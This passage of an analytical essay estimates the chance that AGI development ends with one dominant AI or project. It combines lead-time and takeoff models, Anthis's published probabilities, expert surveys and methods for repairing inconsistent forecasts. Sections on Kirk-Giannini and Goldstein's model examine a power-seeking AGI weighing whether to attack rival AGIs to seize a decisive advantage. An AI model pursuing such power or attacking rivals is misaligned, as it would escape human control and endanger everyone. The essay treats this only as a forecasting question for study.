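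The choice of model can matter more than any of the data. Suppose an attack takes a month and a defence takes two weeks. With OpenAI's 2.3-month lead as the median, the first AGI wins 86% of the time, compared with an average of 12% under the contest criterion. If an attack takes six months and a defence takes one, the chance drops to 23%. (The attack and defence times are invented.)

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which the draft quotes in a footnote, describes an intermediate case. A project has a six-month lead and a takeoff that lasts a year. It takes nine months to reach the "crossover" point, where the AI itself drives most of its further improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before a rival on the same schedule reaches crossover, and Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

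If passing crossover is what protects the runner-up, the lead needs to exceed only the final three months of a year-long takeoff. The chance that the lead is long enough then rises from 39% to 79% on the curve with the 0.74-year median, and from 3% to 41% on the curve with the 2.3-month median. A year-long takeoff that speeds up towards the end can therefore be as favourable to the leader as a three-month one.

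Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom about the shape of takeoff, but only because their basic model assumes that an attack always succeeds against an unfinished defence and always fails against a finished one. They acknowledge that the shape and speed of takeoff would matter again if success depended on relative strength. In one formula they suggest, the leader's chance of winning is C₁^m ÷ (C₁^m + C₂^m), where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and its rival spend on the conflict. A leader with twice the computing power wins 67% of the time if m is 1 and 80% if m is 2. Making success depend on relative strength seems more realistic, since defences are rarely perfect.

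#### Getting a probability from the basic model

Ranking the three times by length is enough to set a lower bound on the chance of a unipolar outcome. The outcome is unipolar if either the lag or the defence time alone exceeds the attack time. In the draft's example, someone expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. The orderings that guarantee a unipolar outcome have a total probability of 92%, so the chance is at least 92%. The other 8% could go either way. If defence took exactly half as long as attack, the outcome would also be unipolar whenever the lag was longer than the defence time. That covers half of the 8%, which would raise the bound to 96%.

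With full distributions in place of rankings, the answer can be almost anything. For average times of 60 days for the lag, six for an attack and three for a defence, the draft gets a probability close to 100%. For 15, 30 and three days, it gets 0.3%. (The draft gives no units, so the days are for illustration.)

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour high probabilities, partly because of research on cybersecurity. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both find the same one. With larger investments, the defender may find nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may shift to the defender.

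Something like this investment is under way. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, over 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. Before the public could use Mythos, Anthropic's partners had been using a preview to find and fix bugs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend such a head start for defenders because it shortens defence time. This head start doesn't settle the balance between attack and defence, since an attacker could search for flaws with the same tools.

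#### When the first AGI might not attack

Later versions of the model let the AGIs choose. An AGI that maximises expected utility attacks if its chance of victory, weighted by what victory and failure are worth to it, makes attacking better than leaving its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 100, leaving the rival alone 50 and a failed attack 0. The AGI then attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If retaliation makes failure worth −900, it needs to be over 95% confident. An AGI that is 92% confident would attack in the first case and not in the second, so the outcome changes from probably unipolar to multipolar without any change in lead or takeoff. (The utilities are invented.)

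According to the draft, letting the second AGI attack too changes little. Its attack succeeds only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the first AGI's defence time, and attacking exposes it to an earlier strike. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes both AGIs more cautious, since either might be hit first.

Extra rivals make a unipolar outcome less likely because the winner has to beat them all. If the leader has a 90% chance against each of five rivals, and the contests are independent, its chance of beating everyone is 59%. If all five have the same weaknesses, the chance could stay near 90%. (These figures are invented too.)

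All versions assume that the AGIs can't reach a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway, and that each side has reason to hide its strength. They accept that multipolar outcomes would become more likely if large gains from trade gave the leader a reason to keep its word. Their high probabilities therefore apply only if a power-seeking AGI also expects to win, finds failure tolerable and can't make a credible bargain.

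### Objections to the lead-time model

Under the contest criterion, only the passage of time can erode a lead. Several objections to this assumption change the curve in different ways. The table applies each objection, with an invented effect size, to the original curve, which has a median of 0.74 years.

| Version of the model | Three-month takeoff | Six months | One year | Two years | Average |
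|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 63% | 39% | 15% | 45% |
| 5% monthly chance that a rival steals or copies the leading system | 68% | 46% | 21% | 4% | 30% |
| Leader and runner-up merge | 98% | 92% | 76% | 44% | 74% |
| 20% chance of dominance even if the lead is too short | 83% | 70% | 51% | 32% | 56% |
| 3% monthly chance that a rival's attack stops the leader | 72% | 52% | 27% | 7% | 35% |

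A rival that steals the leading system catches up at once. A longer takeoff gives thieves more time, so the curve becomes steeper. A 5% monthly risk of theft has the same effect as cutting the median lead from 0.74 to 0.45 years. Anyone who derives the lead from recent data should add only the risk of theft above today's level, because the measured gaps already include the effect of current copying.

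**Mergers and state takeover.** If a government forces the two leading projects to merge, the third project becomes the runner-up, and the lead is two gaps long instead of one. The table assumes that the two gaps are independent and follow the same curve. This merger raises the chance of a unipolar outcome more than any other change in the table. If it has a one-in-three chance of happening, the chance of a unipolar outcome, averaged over both cases, would be about 55%. A merger among the followers could lower that chance, since their combined resources might shorten the lead.

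**Dominance after a slow takeoff.** The contest entry's own list of ways to lose control of AGI includes a "soft" takeoff that still leads to a decisive strategic advantage. A leader could gain that advantage through a larger economy, better weapons or more computing power, even though its rivals also have AGI. If we accept this objection, the chance of dominance depends less on takeoff speed. In the table, it doubles for a two-year takeoff but rises by only four points for a three-month one.

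*The Polarity Problem* finds that a lagging AGI is unlikely to strike first. But a government with nuclear weapons or skilled saboteurs doesn't need AGI to attack a datacentre, and a longer takeoff gives it more time to notice what is happening. The table assumes that a successful attack restores the balance. If the attack instead made the attacker dominant, the outcome would still be unipolar.

Theft and attacks hurt the leader most when takeoff is slow, but a gradual route to dominance also helps it most then. A forecaster who accepts all these objections has little reason to expect the average to move far, but should be much less confident in the low figures for slow takeoffs.

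### Choosing the weight

The averages so far use an invented combined weight of 70% for takeoffs of a year or less. With the 0.74-year median lead, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 57% in those cases and 15% in the two-year case, so shifting ten points of weight from the two-year case to the shorter takeoffs raises the average chance by about four points.

The 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey is not a probability of fast takeoff, because the question was about what AI could do by the end of 2030, not how long takeoff would last. If AGI arrives in 2035 and superintelligence follows within a month, takeoff is fast although progress by 2030 may not have been rapid. A reader looking for a published weight might well use the 23%, which would lower the average from 45% to 25%.

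The 23% is also a forecast of how panellists will vote, not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will receive 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* distinguishes three quantities that the original report conflated: the probability of rapid progress, the probability that most panellists will choose "rapid", and the share of panellists who will. In its example, an expert believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Together, these figures imply a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid". At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted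 misreading the question, so the published figure may mix answers to different questions.

We can try to work backwards from the share to a probability. If a fraction r of panellists would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and a fraction s would choose it otherwise, an expert whose stated share is an average over both cases believes in rapid progress with probability:

p = (23% − s) ÷ (r − s)

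The values of r and s here are invented. If r is 90% and s is 20%, p is 4%. If r is 90% and s is 5%, p is 21%, and if r is 60% and s is 5%, p is 33%. If we ignored the difference between rapid progress and fast takeoff and used these as weights, the average chance of a unipolar outcome would be between 17% and 29%.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the design, arguing that a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored, unlike an answer to a direct question about how rapid progress was. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, a point the critique accepted as fair. This defence justifies asking the question, but it doesn't make the answer usable as a weight. The critique suggested also asking for the direct probability, which would have provided a weight alongside the scoreable forecast.

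Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, and that it might have anchored the answers. A member of the LEAP team replied that respondents only had to choose the closest scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow one. The first objection now looks weak for AI's research abilities, because the slow scenario has AI rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030, and models were already helping to prove theorems by November 2026. Anchoring could still have affected the answers, since the survey didn't test another version of the question.

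A better weight would come from a forecast of the time between AGI and superintelligence. The closest published figure is the Metaculus median of 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, which implies a less than 50% chance that the transition takes a year or less. A weight of 50% would put the average chance of a unipolar outcome at 36% with the median lead of 0.74 years, and at 9% with OpenAI's lead of 2.3 months. Both averages could be too low, because weak AGI comes before AGI proper, and the transition from AGI proper to superintelligence may be shorter.

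## Estimates that list unipolarity, takeoff and catastrophe separately

Some forecasters publish separate probabilities for dominance, takeoff speed and catastrophe without saying how the three are related. Anthis does this in a list last updated on 10 March 2026. Besides the 75% for a single superintelligence that outgrows any one government, Anthis gives 70% to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the "soft" versus "hard" debate as it stood in 2021, and 70% to AGI not leading to the extinction of human society. The list has no figure for a unipolar outcome given slow takeoff, but these numbers rule out many possible values.

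### How far two likely events must overlap

Anthis puts the chance of a unipolar outcome at 75% and the chance of a slower takeoff at 70%, which leaves 30% for a faster one. Even if every faster takeoff had a unipolar outcome, those cases would account for only 30 of the 75 percentage points. The other 45 must come from slower takeoffs, so the chance of a unipolar outcome given a slower takeoff is at least 45/70, or 64%.

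This is an example of the Fréchet bounds, which bear the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For any two events A and B:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Dividing the bounds on P(A and B) by P(B) gives the bounds on P(A|B). The lower bound is above zero only if P(A) and P(B) add up to more than 100%.

| Condition | Probability | Unipolar futures that meet it, out of 100 | Unipolar, given the condition |
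|---|---|---|---|
| Slower takeoff | 70% | 45 to 70 | 64% to 100% |
| Faster takeoff | 30% | 5 to 30 | 17% to 100% |
| No extinction | 70% | 45 to 70 | 64% to 100% |
| Extinction | 30% | 5 to 30 | 17% to 100% |

The two takeoff ranges are linked, because the slower and faster cases must average out to 75%. If the figure for slower takeoff is 64%, the figure for faster takeoff must be 100%, and if slower takeoff is at 100%, faster takeoff must be at 17%. If a faster takeoff makes dominance at least as likely as a slower one does, the figure for slower takeoff lies between 64% and 75%, and the figure for faster takeoff between 75% and 100%.

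The bounds weaken quickly as conditions are added. Slower takeoff and no extinction must occur together in at least 40 of the 100 futures. If they occur together in exactly 40, those could include all 25 futures that aren't unipolar, so the chance of a unipolar outcome given both conditions could be as low as 38%. Small errors in the inputs also change the bounds. If Anthis's 75% and 70% are each five points too high, the 64% minimum drops to 54%.

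The probabilities must also describe the same set of futures. An estimate of takeoff speed assumes that a takeoff happens, but the 75% may also cover futures without superintelligence. If it does, the 75% becomes at least 77% given that superintelligence arrives, because Anthis gives a 97% chance that superintelligence is physically possible. The minimum given a slower takeoff then rises to 68%.

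### What Anthis's events include

The 64% minimum may not conflict with the contest tree's 40% after a slow takeoff, because Anthis's "slower" takeoffs include many that are fast by our definition. The list gives a 77% chance that less than a year will separate the first AGI from the first superintelligence. By the Fréchet bound, the list's probabilities imply at least a 47% chance of a takeoff that is slower than the midpoint of the 2021 debate but still takes under a year.

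The 77% in the main table is probably out of date. The changelog records a drop from 77% to 67% in March 2026, but describes the event as a gap of *at least* a year. Anthis explains that the first AGI may need a large share of the world's computing power to run at human speed, which would make a longer gap more likely. The figure that fell to 67% is therefore probably the chance of a gap under a year.

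| Chance of a gap under a year | Unipolar, given under a year | Unipolar, given a year or more |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (main table) | 68% to 97% | 0% to 100% |
| 67% (likeliest reading) | 63% to 100% | 24% to 100% |
| 33% (changelog as worded) | 24% to 100% | 63% to 100% |

With a one-year cut-off, the likeliest reading allows any figure above 24% for slow takeoff, so it is compatible with the tree's 40%.

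Anthis also sets the threshold for dominance lower than ruling the world. If only 60% of Anthis's unipolar futures (an invented figure) led to world domination, the 75% would become 45%. The minimum given a slower takeoff would then be 21%, again low enough to be consistent with the tree's 40%.

Anthis's event doesn't require lasting dominance either. Manifold has a betting question that copies Anthis's sentence, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. In the comments, Anthis explains that the answer is yes if the first superintelligence becomes more powerful than any single government before anyone creates a second. Later competition doesn't change the answer, so a superintelligence that reached that point in one month and met an equal rival the next would count, although the outcome could still be multipolar.

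The comparison with the 40% given no catastrophe from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* runs into a different problem. That essay's catastrophes include futures in which people survive but have lost control, and Anthis's "no extinction" presumably includes many of these too. Suppose half of the essay's catastrophes leave people alive. The essay's chance of no extinction is then 71%, almost the same as Anthis's. If one AI rules in all the futures where people survive without control, the chance that one nation or one AI dominates, given no extinction, is 65%, just above Anthis's minimum. If one AI rules in a third of them, it is 37%. (The half and the two shares are invented.)

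Anthis also warns that the extinction figure only roughly captures an idea, because outcomes form a spectrum. One listed example is a working society of digital minds devoted to one person's goals. That future would probably be unipolar, but people could disagree about whether human society had gone extinct.

### How the 75% has changed

The changelog gives the date and reason for each revision since January 2022. It lists no change to the 70% estimate for a slower takeoff, so we can work out how the minimum has moved.

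| Date | Median year for AGI | Unipolar | Minimum given a slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2022 | 2062 | 65% | 50% |
| April 2022 | 2055 | 65% | 50% |
| February 2023 | 2048 | 70% | 57% |
| November 2024 | 2036 | 75% | 64% |
| March 2026 | 2032 | 75% | 64% |

Anthis attributes both increases in the unipolar estimate to shorter timelines. Since the odds of a faster takeoff stayed at 30%, the ten-point rise must come from higher odds of dominance within one or both kinds of takeoff. If the odds of dominance in a slower takeoff hadn't changed, those in a faster takeoff would have had to rise by about 33 points.

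The news behind the shorter timelines may not have justified raising the estimate. In February 2023, Anthis cited the money flowing into AGI and an apparent arms race between Microsoft and Google. More money could speed up the leader, but a close race between two rich companies also makes it less likely that either will be the only one with a superintelligence for long.

The 2026 update moved the median by four years and left the estimate at 75%. In the two earlier revisions, a five-point rise accompanied a shift of seven years in one case and twelve in the other. At those rates, a four-year shift would change the estimate by two or three points, and Anthis has only ever given it in multiples of five. If the expected delay between AGI and superintelligence grew longer, that may also have cancelled the effect. The unchanged estimate is therefore weak evidence that Anthis no longer thinks timelines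 matter.

Manifold's users were somewhat less confident than Anthis. Their market stood at 64% in December 2025, the same as in April. The page also shows 18 and Ṁ321 without labels, probably the number of traders and the amount they had bet. The Ṁ stands for mana, a play currency that, according to Manifold, nobody can convert into cash. With so little trading and a closing date in 2300, the price mainly reflects the opinions of a few people some years ago. A comment that describes ChatGPT as less than 20 weeks old dates the discussion to early 2023, when Anthis's own estimate was 65% or 70%. The 11-point gap between the market and Anthis's current 75% may mean that Anthis has updated since then and the traders haven't.

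### Older lists in the same format

Anthis's list is modeled on two earlier ones, by the writers Brian Tomasik and Pablo Stafforini. Tomasik's, on the website Reducing Suffering, gives a 72% chance that "a singleton of some sort" will eventually control Earth and a 70% chance of a soft takeoff. Stafforini gave 70% and 55% in *My beliefs* (2015) and later changed both to 60% in *My beliefs, updated*.

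| List | Single dominant actor | Slower or soft takeoff | Minimum for dominance, given that takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2026 | 75% | 70% | 64% |
| Tomasik, Reducing Suffering | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| Stafforini, 2015 | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Stafforini, updated | 60% | 60% | 33% |

Stafforini's revision lowered the estimated chance of a singleton by ten percentage points. The minimum chance of a singleton given a soft takeoff fell by twelve points, even though the estimated chance of a soft takeoff rose.

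Some of these singletons could be world governments that did not result from AI. Tomasik gives a 25% chance that a full world government will develop before human-level AGI, and Stafforini's updated list gives 10%. If every such government became the lasting singleton, the chance of a singleton arising some other way would be 47% for Tomasik and 50% for Stafforini. The minimum chance of such a singleton given a soft takeoff would then be 24% and 17%, respectively.

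Tomasik describes most of the numbers as quick intuitive guesses. Stafforini grades each belief by how well it would survive further thought, and gives the belief about soft takeoff a "lowish" grade and the one about a singleton a "medium". The 64% and 60% bounds are each calculated from two such guesses, so they are not precise limits on what Anthis and Tomasik believe.

### Ratings that add up to more than 100%

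Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked a larger group separate questions about takeoff and polarity. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely various developments were and 42 on how much impact these would have. Respondents included AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums, and their knowledge of the field ranged from basic to expert. Kilian and colleagues revised the paper in November 2023, but the answers date from 2022 and are best treated as a record of opinion at that time. Respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was most likely 20 to 40 years away.

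For each development, respondents chose a verbal probability band, such as "somewhat likely" for 60–80%, and the researchers averaged the answers. On the survey form, the researchers told respondents to assume that AI can become radically transformative this century and that no other catastrophe disrupts its development, so the ratings are conditional on both assumptions.

The average ratings for who would have advanced AI were 66% for several leading companies ("multipolar"), 49% for the general public through open-source software ("decentralized") and 38% for a single lab or government programme ("centralized"). These add up to 153%. The four takeoff options add up to 188%, with 55% for each of two kinds of moderate takeoff, 45% for fast and 33% for slow.

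Verbal bands can push a total above 100% even when a respondent's beliefs are consistent. Someone who believes the three chances are 65%, 25% and 10% would choose "somewhat likely", "somewhat unlikely" (20–40%) and "very unlikely" (5–20%), and the midpoints add up to 112.5%. But consistent beliefs about three mutually exclusive options can't produce a midpoint total above about 133%, so the bands alone don't explain the 153%.

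The totals exceed 100% mainly because Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each option independently. They acknowledged that not all the options exclude one another. For example, a system might start in one lab and later spread to several companies, so a respondent could reasonably give high ratings to two of the three options. Some respondents may also have used "even chance" to mean "don't know". Answering 50% to everything would produce totals of 150% and 200%, close to the actual ones.

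#### Three ways to normalise

To treat the three options as mutually exclusive, we have to shrink the ratings until they add up to 100%, and the result depends on the method. The simplest method divides each rating by the total. Another subtracts the same amount from each, here about 18 points. A third treats the ratings as independent probabilities and keeps only the cases in which exactly one option comes true. For "centralized", this means multiplying 38% by the probabilities that the other two don't come true (34% and 51%), then dividing by the sum of the equivalent products for all three options.

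| Option | Average rating | Divide by the total | Subtract equally | Exactly one comes true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | 66% | 43% | 48% | 55% |
| Decentralized | 49% | 32% | 31% | 27% |
| Centralized | 38% | 25% | 20% | 17% |

The order is the same in every column, so the survey supports the conclusion that respondents found a single controlling project the least likely of the three. The figure for "centralized" is much less certain than the order and can be anything from 17% to 38%.

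The number of options on the form also affects the result. Dividing each rating by the total gives fast takeoff 24%. But the form split moderate takeoff into an "uncontrolled" and a "competitive" version, and respondents rated each at 55%. If we count these as one option rated at 55%, fast takeoff gets 34%.

"Centralized" describes who has the system when it is first built, so none of these figures is the probability of a unipolar outcome. A lone project might never become dominant, and one of several competitors might become dominant later. As an invented example, if a centralized start leads to dominance 60% of the time and any other start 10% of the time, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 29% with the raw rating, 22% after dividing by the total and 19% with the third method.

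#### What the missing joint question leaves open

The survey didn't ask how likely centralized AI would be if takeoff were fast. If we take the raw ratings of 38% for centralized AI and 45% for fast takeoff as probabilities, the chance of centralized AI given a fast takeoff is between 0% and 84%. If we normalise the ratings by dividing by their totals, it is between 0% and 100%. If takeoff is not fast, the chance of centralized AI is at most 69% with the raw ratings and 33% with the normalised ones. "Fast" in this survey meant minutes, hours or days, so "not fast" includes takeoffs of several months.

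Kilian and colleagues scored each pair of developments by averaging the two ratings. For example, human-level AGI at 51% and a competitive takeoff at 55% gave a score of 53%. This can't be the probability that both happen, which by the Fréchet bounds is between 6% and 51%. They used the scores to sort possible futures into four scenarios, and *AI alternative futures*, the online call for respondents, stresses that the project was meant to explore scenarios, not predict them. The scores are suitable for that purpose but shouldn't be read as joint probabilities.

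The paper also reports correlations, and its analysis puts fast takeoff and centralized AI in the same cluster. A correlation between ratings means that people who rate one event highly tend to rate the other highly, which can happen even if none of them thinks a fast takeoff would make centralized AI more likely. For example, suppose one respondent gives both events an 80% chance, another gives both 20%, and both think that learning of a fast takeoff shouldn't change the odds of centralized AI. Their ratings would still correlate perfectly.

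## Repairing inconsistent probabilities and pooling different forecasters

Anthis's list contains too few probabilities to determine the chance of a unipolar outcome after a slower takeoff. Forecasters can also give so many probabilities that they are inconsistent with one another. In November 2020, LessWrong invited its readers to give probabilities for a list of questions about AGI. Some of the questions overlapped enough to reveal contradictions in the answers.

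By January 2021, 86 people had used the forecasting service Elicit to estimate the probability that a single AGI or AGI project would achieve a decisive strategic advantage. Their pooled estimate was 62%. They had made 115 predictions, so the pool may include answers that people later revised. Sempere (2021) ranked Elicit well below Metaculus for quality in *Updated polymarket & elicit fetchers*, the notes to a tool that gathers forecasts from many sites.

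The question's wording leaves open whether to assume that someone builds AGI. Readers also put the chance of an existential catastrophe before AGI at 12%. If the 62% is conditional on AGI and such a catastrophe would prevent AGI, the unconditional figure is at most 88% of 62%, or about 55%.

Other answers on the list limit what the 62% can imply about particular scenarios. Readers gave a 76% chance that an arms race would be under way two years before superintelligent AGI, with at least two competing projects technologically within two years of each other. By the Fréchet bounds, the chance of a decisive advantage given an arms race is then between 49% and 82%. Readers also gave a 37% chance to an existential catastrophe caused by AGI, so the chance of a decisive advantage given no such catastrophe is between 39% and 98%. The 40% from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is just above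 the bottom of that range. These bounds treat the pooled answers as one person's beliefs, although a somewhat different group answered each question.

### When three answers fix the fourth

For four of the questions, readers estimated the overall chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, the chance that economic growth speeds up slowly (world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one), the chance of catastrophe if growth speeds up slowly, and the chance of catastrophe if it speeds up quickly. By the law of total probability, any three of these answers determine the fourth.

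One reader settled on three answers and found that together these implied a 47.6% chance of catastrophe given fast growth. The reader's intuitive estimate was 41%, but the reader decided to enter the implied figure. Another reader objected that the first three answers deserve no more trust than the fourth, since only the order of the questions determines which comes last. It would be better to revise all four together, keeping them as intuitive as possible while making them consistent.

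The pooled answers are also slightly inconsistent. Readers gave slow growth a 61% chance, with catastrophe at 37% under slow growth and 47% under fast growth. Together these imply a 41% chance of catastrophe, four points above the 37% that readers gave directly. About 30 people answered each of the growth questions, compared with 102 for the overall one, so the gap may only reflect who answered. The weight on slow growth doesn't explain the gap, since Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) stood at 57% in April 2025, and using that figure instead changes the implied total by less than half a point.

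Some forecasts look contradictory but are consistent because they allow for a third outcome. One reader thought AI would probably kill everyone before the economy could grow that fast, in which case output would double neither over four years nor in one. The formula for total risk then needs a third term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slow growth has a 40% chance and a 30% risk of catastrophe, fast growth has a 10% chance and a 40% risk, and the remaining 50% of futures have a 90% risk. The total risk is 61%. Anyone who assumed that "not slow" meant "fast" would calculate 36% and wrongly conclude that the forecaster had made an error.

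Badly worded or misread questions also distort estimates. The growth question at first referred to a doubling of GDP growth instead of GDP, so a rise from 0.5% to 1% a year would have counted. The pooled answer to that version was 47%, compared with 61% for the corrected one. In a discussion of two other answers that seemed hard to reconcile, one reader realised they had misread a question and lowered their estimate. No formula would have found that mistake, so it makes sense to check what people meant before adjusting their numbers.

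### Finding the nearest consistent set

Suppose a forecaster gives a unipolar outcome a 33% chance overall, a 64% chance if takeoff is fast and 40% if it is slow, and gives fast takeoff a 30% chance. The last three figures imply an overall chance of 47%, not 33%.

Bruno de Finetti called a set of probabilities coherent if no combination of bets priced at them is certain to lose. This forecaster's probabilities are not coherent. Suppose a bookmaker pays the forecaster 33 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the outcome is unipolar. The bookmaker then sells the forecaster two tickets that each pay $1 for a unipolar outcome. One costs 64 cents and is refunded if takeoff is slow, and the other costs 40 cents and is refunded if takeoff is fast. If the outcome is unipolar, the dollar the bookmaker collects covers the dollar owed on the ticket that was not refunded. The bookmaker therefore makes 31 cents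 if takeoff is fast and 7 cents if it is slow, whether or not the outcome is unipolar.

The forecaster could restore coherence by changing a single number, but the result depends heavily on which one.

| The only number revised | Stated | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Unipolar, overall | 33% | 47% |
| Unipolar, given fast takeoff | 64% | 17% |
| Unipolar, given slow takeoff | 40% | 20% |
| Fast takeoff | 30% | No value works |

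Changing the chance of fast takeoff can't remove the inconsistency, because a weighted average of 64% and 40% is never as low as 33%. Lowering only the probability of dominance after a fast takeoff could remove it, but dominance would then be less likely after a fast takeoff than after a slow one, which the forecaster surely doesn't believe.

The LessWrong reply suggests spreading the correction over all four numbers. To turn this into a method, we need a measure of how far a new set is from the stated one. The usual choice is the sum of squared differences. With u for the overall chance, f for the chance of fast takeoff, and a and b for the chances of a unipolar outcome after fast and slow takeoffs, the task is to minimise

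(u − 0.33)² + (f − 0.30)² + (a − 0.64)² + (b − 0.40)²

while keeping u = fa + (1 − f)b. The solution is about 42% overall, 28% for fast takeoff, 62% given fast takeoff and 34% given slow takeoff. The overall chance moves furthest, by 8.5 points. The figure for slow takeoff moves by six points and the other two by a little over two each, because changing them does less to close the gap.

### What the choice of distance assumes

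Weighting the squared distances equally makes sense if the forecaster's stated numbers are honest but imprecise reports of coherent beliefs, and all four are equally imprecise. Often some are more precise than others. Someone may have thought for years about the overall chance of dominance and made up the conditional figures on the spot, in which case the repair should penalize changes to the overall figure more heavily. The table compares several repairs of the same four numbers.

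| | Stated | Equal weights | Overall figure counts four times | Overall figure counts a quarter | Distance measured on joint probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar, overall | 33% | 42% | 37% | 45% | 38% |
| Fast takeoff | 30% | 28% | 25% | 29% | 30% |
| Unipolar, given fast | 64% | 62% | 60% | 63% | 48% |
| Unipolar, given slow | 40% | 34% | 29% | 38% | 33% |

The last column shows the forecaster's same conditional beliefs as joint probabilities: 19% for "fast and unipolar" and 28% for "slow and unipolar". In this form, the repaired chance given fast takeoff falls to 48% instead of 62%. A five-point change in the joint probability changes the conditional one by 16 points, because fast takeoff has only a 30% chance. It seems best to measure distance on the numbers the forecaster stated, since those are the ones they considered.

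Squared distance also treats a move from 1% to 6% the same as a move from 50% to 55%. Suppose someone gives a unipolar outcome 1% and a multipolar outcome 89%, and no other outcome is possible. The least-squares repair adds five points to each, which multiplies the smaller chance by six. Dividing both by their total gives 1.1% and 98.9%. Division minimises a different distance, relative entropy, which penalises proportional changes. The choice of distance also explains why subtracting equally and dividing by the total gave different answers for the survey ratings that added up to 153%. For very unlikely outcomes, dividing is usually more sensible.

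Another argument for squared distance is that, under the quadratic penalty, the nearest coherent probabilities score better than the incoherent ones whatever happens. De Finetti showed that this holds for any incoherent set of unconditional probabilities. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2017) gives an example in which Amira, an expert on influenza, puts the chance that the next flu pandemic comes in 2019 at 50%, and the chance that it doesn't at 10%. The nearest coherent pair, 70% and 30%, scores better than hers whether or not the pandemic comes that year.

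The guarantee does not cover the four-number repair, because nobody can score a conditional forecast when its condition fails. With equal weights, the repaired set has a lower penalty than the original if the outcome is unipolar but a higher one if it is multipolar. The repair makes the forecaster's beliefs consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Panels whose members answer different questions

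Now suppose four people each supplied one of the four numbers. Nobody has contradicted themselves, but their answers can't all be right. The same calculation gives the panel 42%, 28%, 62% and 34%, so a method for repairing one person's beliefs can also combine several people's.

*Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls this the coherent approximation principle and credits it to a 2006 paper by Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi. The principle is to alter the experts' stated beliefs as little as possible. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, explain that ordinary averaging works only if every expert is coherent and answers every question. Real experts may contradict themselves and may prefer to judge only the events they feel comfortable with.

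Published estimates of dominance leave gaps of this kind. Metaculus gives an overall figure with no breakdown by takeoff speed, while the contest tree gives figures for fast and slow takeoffs, but only for futures with a catastrophe. The method can handle such gaps if the sources define each event the same way. If it were applied to these figures as they stand, it would treat a difference in definitions as an error and adjust both sources' figures to remove it.

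The number of people who answer each question also affects the result. If ten people say 33% overall and one person supplies the other three numbers, the panel's overall chance is 35%, because the calculation counts the departure from 33% ten times, once for each person. This weighting is reasonable if the ten reached their views independently, but not if they all copied the same forecast.

Four inconsistent probabilities are easy to repair, but 30 yes-or-no events have more than a billion possible combinations. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, addresses how to compute consistent probabilities for a whole panel of forecasters.

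#### Repairing before or after averaging

When several people answer every question but some contradict themselves, we could repair each person's answers and then average them, or average first and then repair the result. In Pettigrew's example, a second expert, Benito, gives a 20% chance that the pandemic will come in 2019 and a 60% chance that it won't. The table shows the panel's probability of a 2019 pandemic under each procedure. The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product.

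| Average | Repair | Repair first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Add equally | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary | Divide by the total | 54% | 50% |
| Geometric | Add equally | 50% | 54% |
| Geometric | Divide by the total | 56% | 56% |

Repairing the forecasts before or after averaging them gives the same result if both steps minimise the same kind of distance. Ordinary averages match a repair that adds the same amount to every probability, as long as none reaches zero, and geometric averages match one that divides every probability by the same number. Anyone who combines an average with the other kind of repair also has to justify the order of the steps.

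We may also be able to use coherence to decide which forecasters to trust. Superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence, and *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* builds on earlier work that gives coherent forecasters more weight. But a perfectly coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Weighting by coherence also requires several related answers from each person. A forecaster who publishes a single number can't contradict themselves, so the method would be unfair to anyone who published a detailed set.

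### Averaging conditionals or conditioning averages

Even if every forecaster is coherent, there are two ways to combine their conditional estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives fast takeoff an 80% chance and a unipolar outcome a 90% chance if takeoff is fast. Another gives 10% and 30% for the same two questions. (These figures are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source.) Their conditional estimates average 60%.

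Alternatively, we can average the forecasters' probabilities for every outcome and then calculate the chance of a unipolar outcome given a fast takeoff. The first forecaster gives "fast and unipolar" a 72% chance and the second gives it 3%, for an average of 37.5%. Their average for fast takeoff is 45%. Dividing 37.5 by 45 gives 83%, which is 23 points higher than the average of their conditional estimates.

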